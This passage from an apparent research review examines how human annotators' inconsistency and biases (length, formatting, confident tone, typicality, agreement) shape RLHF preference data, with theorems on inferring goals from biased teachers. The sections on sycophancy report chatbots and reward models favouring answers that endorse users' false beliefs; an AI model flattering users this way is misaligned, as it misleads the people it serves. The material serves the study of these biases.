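Annotators often scored the two requests about app security very differently, but their differences cancelled out in the average. With the reactor requests, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, so adding annotators would not remove the effect. This is the audit's best evidence that wording systematically biases scores, if the two reactor requests are equivalent. One researcher judged the requests in each pair to be equivalent, but the wordings do not match perfectly. For example, only one of the app requests says that the weaknesses will not be exploited.

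Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues found that changing the order in which annotators see examples can also change their labels, according to a summary on Eckman's research page, *Data Quality, Data Centric AI*. In the delivery-van experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced people's choices by changing the question.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question at different times. He concluded that they had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists call such an answer a non-attitude. Non-attitudes differ from the constructed preferences that Slovic described, which rest on real considerations.

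Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response by how much they reveal about a person's values. They applied the scheme to the 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave an identical prompt and reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type of response | What it means | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | 25 | "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return: 10, 50 and 100 |
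| Constructed preference | The person weighs real considerations differently each time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, here one that is still unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

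The researchers would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign the question when preferences are constructed, and fix the task or screen annotators when there are artefacts. They would train on genuine preferences, including those on which people differ.

The sample included only cases with conflicting scores, and about 57% of the 44 were non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many exact repeats received consistent scores, so this percentage does not show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

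The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. They classified cases using the type of content and whether a preference about it seemed plausible, so it largely follows from their criteria that all 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. The researchers nevertheless take this result as support for their scheme. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 may also reflect comparisons between replies. People in PRISM saw several replies side by side, and the same greeting may look excellent beside a poor reply and dull beside a livelier one. If so, the error lies in treating the scores as absolute.

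Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies vary with content and wording. Carelessness is therefore an incomplete explanation, although a person can pass an obvious check and still skim a dull reply.

An annotator can also be consistent without answering the intended question. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, and both would pass a repeat test. The researchers recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

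### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

For their last analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected if the person's ratings were grouped at random

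A ratio near 1 means that a request's theme doesn't help predict how a person will rate it. Most annotators averaged below 1, so theme was at least somewhat predictive of their ratings. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small panels by drawing five annotators for each request and taking a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the result for 18.6% of requests. However, their appendix gives 17 flips when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The published figure seems to come from adding the two counts.

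Whichever figure is right, the ratio doesn't measure whether people rate the same request the same way twice. Someone who rates every privacy request at 90 gets a ratio of 0. Someone who rates mild privacy requests at 20 and serious ones at 90 gets a higher ratio, though this person may be more careful. Filtering by the ratio could remove people who make fine distinctions, which might explain why the remaining panel is stricter. The researchers also do not report how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed, which would show how many requests were close calls anyway.

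Age, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open how the filtering would affect trained models.

### Fatigue and time pressure

Drift during a session is easiest to measure when every item has a correct answer. In the dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers labelled 200 photographs each, with 10 attention checks, and their average accuracy was 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed three of these workers through the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse and passed only six of the ten checks. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. This worker passed eight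 checks, so a simple attention test might not catch such a decline. The researchers picked all three workers because their accuracy had changed, so the examples show that drift happens but not that it is common.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs that annotators were labelling without much thought. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, and the study measured how many times in a row each person gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two of the three annotators, whose long runs became more frequent in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

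This looks like fatigue, but the mix of texts could also produce it. If three labels are equally common and the texts are in random order, runs of the same label average 1.5 texts. If one label instead applies to 60% of the texts and the others to 20% each, the average rises to 1.8 without any fatigue. The fall in agreement makes fatigue more plausible, but the evidence is weak because there were only three annotators.

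Changes between sessions may be as important as changes within them. One of the two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The other annotator's rate hardly changed after the first fifth of the work.

Speed alone is a poor sign of fatigue. In the data behind *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotators became faster over roughly the first 25 tweets, probably because they were learning the task.

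Researchers who want to account for annotator fatigue have so little data that they must assume how large its effect is. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) found no published values for how fatigue affects performance on specific labelling tasks. Its simulation assumed that tiredness might begin after 50 annotations, and in one example subtracted 2% from performance at each threshold. Data on time pressure are also scarce. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that hurried annotators may rely on superficial features, and advise developers to watch for unusually fast work, but they did not measure the effect.

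None of the people in these drift studies compared chatbot answers. Comparing answers takes more reading than labelling a photograph, so annotators might tire sooner, but the work is also more varied.

### Distress and the "rater state" hypothesis

Some annotators spend their days reading about violence and abuse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that lasting stress could change what these annotators reward. The paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data.

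The proposal changes the Bradley–Terry model by making the reward depend on the annotator's state s, which includes mood, attention and self-control:

P(A over B, in state s) = logistic(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The training data then average over all the states annotators were in. Suppose a calm annotator values a measured answer 1 unit above a comforting one, and a distressed annotator values it 0.5 units below. The first chooses the measured answer 73% of the time and the second 38%. If a fifth of the judgements come from distressed annotators, the measured answer is still chosen in 66% of comparisons. If 70% come from them, it is chosen in only 48%, and the reward model learns to score the comforting answer higher.

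Annotators' states add only random error if they vary independently around a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction is a systematic bias, even if annotators are independent of one another. When annotators also have the same workload and see the same upsetting material, their errors become correlated. High agreement among them would then not prove that their labels are good, because they could all be biased in the same direction.

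Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. Workers may move between safety labelling and preference ranking and carry the strain with them, or they may encounter distressing material in the ranking itself. The researchers acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and much less from preference ranking.

Their proposed audit would look for traces in the answers of publicly available models, especially a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity". It would measure features such as how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings, and how much of the answer this takes up before the advice begins. They have not yet shown that anyone can measure this style reliably.

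Finding a warm, validating style in a model would not show where the style came from. Calm annotators may like such answers too, and a developer may ask for them. Records that link each judgement to the annotator's hours, breaks and earlier tasks would be much stronger evidence, but outside researchers can rarely get them.

### Annotation as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with people who answer without having an opinion, or whose answers depend on how the question is worded. Stephanie Eckman, Barbara Plank and Frauke Kreuter argued in *Position* (2024) that survey research methods could improve training data, and worried that many people who collect it have no training in data collection.

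In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) apply this view to RLHF. They critically read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and find that RLHF falls short of several survey standards, such as defining the population a survey is meant to represent and establishing that its questions measure what they are supposed to measure.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also point out that RLHF differs from an opinion poll, because developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter or merge their disagreements. They therefore describe RLHF as partly a survey and partly content moderation, in which a company decides what a system may say and hires people to apply the decision.

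The meaning of an agreement rate depends on whether annotators are giving their own opinions or applying set rules. Disagreement in a survey can be a finding about the population, while in content moderation it is a failure to apply the rules. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgements, which would tend to raise agreement whether or not the chosen answers were what users wanted. Bai and colleagues left more to the crowdworkers' judgement and got a lower rate. These two rates alone don't show that one group was more careful than the other.

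In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and designing a suitable procedure for each, instead of looking for a single procedure for all of them. For instance, a developer might have specialists check the facts in an answer and ask a representative sample of users about its tone.

Repeating some of the questions is the cheapest survey practice to adopt. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, at least 20 items apart and preferably in separate sessions. A reliable estimate of each person's consistency requires at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to an annotation budget of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that a person with no preference between two greetings, for example, can say so.

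## What annotators reward besides quality: length, confidence, agreement and familiarity

An annotator can be consistent but wrong, for example by always picking the longer of two answers because it looks thorough. Researchers have found several such habits in judgements of chatbot answers. The features these habits reward are hard to separate from quality, since long answers may contain more information and people who know a subject often sound confident.

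### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that RLHF on three datasets relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. Annotators' preference for longer answers seems to have a limit. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

Much of the later evidence comes from arenas, websites where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The sites turn these votes into a ranking of models with the Bradley–Terry formula. A method called style control adds the visible differences between the two answers:

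P(A wins) = logistic(rating of model A − rating of model B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and each g is the weight that best fits the votes. A model that wins partly through heavy formatting gets a lower rating once the formula includes formatting.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied the method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Their fullest analysis covers 127,092 votes on 116 models. The table shows the effect of one answer exceeding the other by one standard deviation in a feature when the two are otherwise evenly matched.

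| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 54% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 53% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 52% |
| More lists | +1.7% (could be chance) | 50% |

These effects are small, and they depend on which other features are in the formula. Bold text raised the odds by 27.0% when the researchers considered it alone and by 19.0% when they added the other formatting features. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to have more lists, headings and words, so we cannot tell from the votes exactly which of these people respond to.

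Small effects can still reorder a ranking when many models have similar scores. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should match independent tests of ability better than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. Adjusting for formatting did not improve the correlation with any of the other six benchmarks either, although all its differences from the raw ranking could be due to chance. Benchmarks are an imperfect standard because they mostly test technical ability, while arena users also ask for recipes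 and career advice. But the comparison does not support the view that formatting is just a distraction from quality.

In the French votes, extra length raised an answer's odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were short, but by only 6.3% when they were already long. This fits a preference for complete answers, since a short answer is more likely to leave something out. Bold text seems to serve more as a shortcut for judging quality. It raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by 3.1% when they had continued the conversation, perhaps because people who have read more rely less on appearance. However, users choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different requests or habits.

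The features that influence votes most vary between arenas. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller arena with 795 votes, lists and bold text had more influence than length, and headings had no effect. Controlling for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst of its ten models from 365 rating points to 208. Such preferences can carry over into training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a model trained with a reward model for English wrote substantially longer answers with more formatting.

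### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by varying it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and for others, to be authoritative and persuasive. They also used two more instructions, one for simple language and one for complex language.

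One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors in them, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers told the workers marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

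| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer errors than the researchers whatever the tone, and the gap was widest for confident answers. They marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in confident ones. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, probably because those were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they were the least accurate of the five kinds.

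The researchers' own figures are less certain. They checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, and they knew what the experiment was about. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed more than the tone. Even so, crowdworkers marked errors three times as often in cautious answers as in confident ones, and the researchers' checks found no evidence that the confident answers were more accurate.

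Limited time is a likely reason for the missed errors. Workers received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would spend less than three minutes on a pair, which is little time to read two answers, look up the facts and go through a list of possible errors.

First impressions also seem to affect how workers judge accuracy. In another part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked factual errors more often, even though an irrelevant answer can be factually correct. Annotators may expect to find mistakes in an answer they dislike, and may stop looking for them if the tone impresses them.

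Training on overall ratings does little to protect a model from this problem. When Hosking and colleagues compared quality ratings with separate reports of errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors mattered much less. Quality ratings also correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68). This does not show that confidence caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident.

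### Agreement with the user

A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake is being sycophantic, and human judgements may be one source of this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had used to train reward models.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each feature was coded +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression then predicted people's choices from the features:

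P(first answer chosen) = logistic(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃)

Here f is the code for a feature and a is its weight. The weight for agreement estimates how much agreeing with the user helps an answer get chosen when the other features are equal. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features captured most of what that model had learned.

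A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

This method separates agreement from quality only as well as GPT-4 can judge quality. If GPT-4 overlooks a difference in usefulness, the regression may attribute that difference to agreement. The feature is also broad, because it covers the user's preferences as well as beliefs. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat matches the user's preferences better without being sycophantic.

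Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which agreeing meant endorsing a false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. For each one, a language model wrote a correction that included an explanation, and a separate persuasive paragraph in favour of the misconception. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each persuasive paragraph and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of texts without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 judgements.

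People usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The paper calls the share of judgements favouring the false answer "non-negligible" and shows it only in a graph. It gives more precise figures for the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. That model scored the false paragraph above a one-line denial for 95% of misconceptions, and above the full correction for 45% of the hardest ones. The first figure may partly reflect length and detail, since the denials were sentences like "I don't think that's right."

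The human result is evidence that a persuasive falsehood can fool people, but not that they enjoy being agreed with. The crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's mistaken belief, so agreement did not flatter them. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that human diets are worse than they used to be because of processed and junk food. The researchers acknowledge that some items on their list may be true.

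Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a measure that separates deserved from undeserved agreement. An AI grader classified each user's claim as valid or not and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two tests, its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's in 92% to 93% of cases.

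The researchers applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which contains users' votes on answers to their own requests, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
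| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally validating. When they differed, annotators preferred the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, earlier work by Cheng and colleagues on four datasets also found that preferred answers were more sycophantic, but only slightly.

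In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the gap is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Much of the preference for agreement in that dataset may therefore have been reasonable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

Chatbot Arena fits their conclusion less well, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. That gap may come from little more than 100 comparisons, which would give it a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, but even the low end would be a clear preference for undeserved agreement. The gaps also include the effects of other traits that tend to come with validating answers, such as politeness or length, because the researchers did not hold these constant.

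Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so they may well enjoy hearing that they behaved well in a quarrel. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if the requests were their own, and they may have had less at stake. This would explain the difference between the two datasets for invalid moral claims, but the datasets also differ in their models and requests. Researchers could test the explanation directly by showing the same two answers to people who hold a belief and people who do not. If believers chose the agreeing answer more often, the pleasure of being agreed with could be part of the reason, but they might also think that answer is correct.

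*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training can amplify a preference for agreement, so even a small preference can matter.

### Familiar text

When researchers asked a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same joke every time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of repetition comes partly from what they call typicality bias, human annotators' preference for familiar text.

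Researchers measured how typical an answer is by how predictable it is to a base model, a language model trained on a large body of text but not yet on preferences. They used data from HelpSteer, in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and tested whether people rated the more predictable answer as more helpful.

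Annotators tended to prefer the more predictable answer. When an answer went from one standard deviation less predictable than its rival to one standard deviation more predictable, its chance of being rated more helpful rose from about 41% to 59%. The increase was 17 or 19 percentage points, depending on which of two base models was used.

Matching the answers on correctness rules out one obvious explanation, but answers with the same rating can still differ in clarity or relevance. Length could also play a part. Later words in a text are often easier to predict because there is more context, so a long answer may be more predictable on average as well as more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated text is worse when it is either very predictable or very unpredictable.

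There are good psychological reasons to expect some bias toward familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* cites research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. But voters in the French arena preferred a more varied vocabulary, which tends to make text less predictable. Both findings could be true, since an answer can be conventional without repeating its words, but they show that "familiar" is too simple a description of what people like.

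The link from this preference to repetitive output is mathematical. Suppose that the reward model's score for an answer is

r = true quality + w × log π₀

where π₀ is the probability of the answer under the original model and w is the strength of the typicality bias. The policy that solves the RLHF problem exactly then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀^(1 + wη) × e^(η × true quality)

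where η is the optimisation pressure. If several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Say one joke starts out twice as likely as another equally good one. With w = 0.5 and η = 4, the exponent is 3, so it becomes eight times as likely. Nobody needs to think the common joke is better for it to crowd out the others.

The size of this effect in practice is less clear. The researchers estimated w as 0.57 and 0.65 using the average log probability per token (a word or part of one), but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For a joke of 20 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to a w of only about 0.03. At η = 4, the joke that started out twice as likely would then become about 2.2 times as likely. The estimate supports the direction of the effect, but a large loss of variety would require much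 higher optimisation pressure or other causes.

Other research points to both preference training and other causes of lost variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which a model kept its variety after training on example answers but lost it when tuned on preferences. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's repeated stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. This repetition came from the training stories and didn't depend on annotators preferring it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

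### When a taste counts as a bias

Someone who chooses a longer answer may want the extra information, and someone grieving may want warmth more than a list of facts. A developer who removes every such preference from the data would overrule people about what they like.

One way to distinguish a preference from a mistake is to ask why the annotator responds to the feature. A person may like bold text because it makes an answer easier to scan, which is not a mistake. But a person who chooses a confident answer because it seems more accurate has made a mistake by their own standard if it is less accurate. A practical test is to ask whether they would keep their choice if they had time to check it.

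Confident wording is the clearest case of bias. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find factual errors, not to say which tone they liked, so when confident wording made them miss errors, it misled them. In the misconception experiment, people chose the false answer more often when the error was harder to spot. The difficulty should have mattered less if they had simply preferred answers that agreed with them, so most of those choices were probably mistakes too.

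The annotator's own standard is not always enough to decide whether agreement is appropriate. A user may knowingly prefer to hear that a quarrel was the other person's fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count such agreement as inappropriate if the claim does not deserve it, even if the user wants it. This is a judgement about what a chatbot ought to do that more preference data cannot settle.

A preference for typical responses raises a different problem, because it does harm only in aggregate. A person who asks for one joke loses nothing by getting a common one, but there is a loss when millions of people get the same joke or students all get the same essay outline, even if each annotator made a reasonable choice.

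The evidence does not yet show how much of the preference for length and formatting is bias. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that arena votes cannot separate bias from quality, since a better model may also organise its answers better. They call for experiments that change the presentation while keeping the content the same.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes close to this design. Raters compared scientific texts written by humans with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but chose the original in a substantial number of cases, and some raters clearly disagreed with others. The wording probably caused the preference, since the content was roughly the same, but the raters were right to prefer the new versions if those really were clearer.

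To separate bias from a sensible preference, an experiment needs a second measurement that is independent of people's choices. After reading one version, people could answer questions about the content or look for errors that the researchers had planted. If people prefer bold text and it also helps them find what they need, it improves the answer, but if they prefer it while learning no more and missing more errors, developers have good reason to correct for that preference.

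The question of what annotators reward besides quality also applies when AI judges replace people. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared expert, non-expert and AI annotators on the same 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref and found that the AI annotator favoured the same traits as the people did, but more strongly.

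## What mathematics says about learning from biased teachers

When annotators keep choosing long or flattering answers, a developer provably cannot tell from the choices, without further assumptions, whether people want such answers or are making a mistake. Other theorems deal with developers who make wrong assumptions about the teacher, combine the judgements of people who disagree, or rely on people who see only part of the agent's work. All these results describe idealised teachers, and most assume unlimited data.

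### Why choices cannot separate goals from errors

The proof comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches a person act and infers what the person wants. They modelled the person as a reward function R, which represents the goal, and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains every bias and limitation. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

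Any behaviour is consistent with any goal, because for every reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed policy π. The observer in the proof already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would not help to identify the goal.

Choosing between two answers is also behaviour, so RLHF has the same problem. Suppose annotators choose an answer that agrees with a user's false claim over one that corrects it in 62% of comparisons. At β = 1, they are choosing as if the agreeing answer's reward were 0.5 higher. At least three kinds of annotator would choose this way.

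| What they want | How they err | Difference they act on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement, by 0.5 | Only at random | 0.5 |
| The correction, by 1 | A friendly tone makes the agreeing answer seem 1.5 better than it is | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| The correction, by 0.5 | They systematically favour what they value less | 0.5 |

The first group wants a chatbot that agrees, and the other two want one that corrects the user. Their comparisons are identical.

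Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way to dismiss absurd ones, does not rule out the third row. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal together. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, and that every action is exactly what the person wants at that moment. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little to the program's length, because it takes only a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner.

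A realistic explanation has to specify each bias in detail, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes it longer than the absurd explanations, but they present this claim as a conjecture. They proved the rest for any reasonable programming language, though "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

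To break the tie, a developer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or how they err that do not come from observing them. Assuming that people usually get closer to their goals than they would by chance rules out the third row. A developer could rule out the first or second by deciding that people's real goal is whatever they would choose if they had enough time to check the answers.

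Another way is to study situations in which the goal is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, mentions research on serving players, who get a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Once the reward is fixed, their behaviour can reveal what they believe about their chances. Participants in the delivery-van experiments were likewise told what each coin and sheep was worth.

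The theorem does not make RLHF hopeless, because every developer assumes something. Standard RLHF assumes the first row of the table, but a good fit to the data cannot justify this assumption, because the other rows fit equally well. The difficulty can persist even when the possible errors are limited to one kind. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a user with confirmation bias in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another environment where the rewards have a different scale. It therefore considers changing what the user experiences instead of only observing the user.

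### The cost of a slightly wrong model

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether assuming a nearly correct model of how people err leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Their algorithm observes a person's actions and picks the reward parameter θ that makes those actions most probable under the assumed model.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In one of the paper's examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are rewarding when a parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers when θ is near 0. The true θ is near 0, but in that case the person greatly overrates a tiny range of numbers around 1. They therefore pick 1, and the algorithm infers that θ is near 1. The range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the person's behaviour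 hardly differs from the model overall, yet the inferred θ is almost as wrong as it could be.

Real people are unlikely to have a bias at exactly the points where the algorithm happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore added an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. More precisely, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c. Then

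average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL(person's behaviour, model's prediction)

If the model is nearly right, the true θ fits the observed actions nearly as well as anything could, and the θ that the algorithm picks fits them at least as well as the true one. Because of the curvature, two values that fit about equally well must be close together. The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

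The assumption can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a grid of nine squares in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even where it holds, the guarantee can be weak. For a short-sighted person, they limit the divergence to

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ is the discount factor the algorithm assumes and γ₂ is the person's own. With five actions, rewards up to 3, γ₁ = 0.98 and γ₂ = 0.9, this comes to 1,200, which rules out practically nothing.

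Their experiments were more encouraging than this formula. Ten people from the researchers' own university played a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. The researchers changed the algorithm's model of the players in steps, from near-perfect play to the way these people really played, and the algorithm's estimate of the pad's position kept improving. However, the algorithm had to infer only one number, and the researchers could build the accurate model because they knew where people were trying to land.

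Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they worked out exactly which deviations from a model an algorithm can tolerate before its error exceeds a chosen limit, and found that very mild deviations can lead to very large errors. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity and data that point to a single best θ. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by perfecting the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models as wrong in most applications, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model will ever be completely right.

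When teachers compare options, the optimistic case is plausible if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, because the Bradley–Terry formula then has roughly the curvature that the guarantee requires. The guarantee does not cover the reward models behind chatbots, which are large neural networks and lack this curvature.

### When errors reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the algorithm knows how the person errs.

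Random errors help, as in the Bradley–Terry model, because they show how much better one option is, while perfect choices show only which one is better. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while noisy behaviour determines it completely.

Systematic errors can be informative too. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars whether or not speed mattered much to them. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. An observer who initially considered four possible preferences equally likely still gave the true one a probability of about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, but about 50% after watching the most short-sighted one.

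Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of error, including excessive optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random tasks. With enough observations, every kind except loss aversion revealed more about the teacher's goals than rational behaviour did, at least at some strength.

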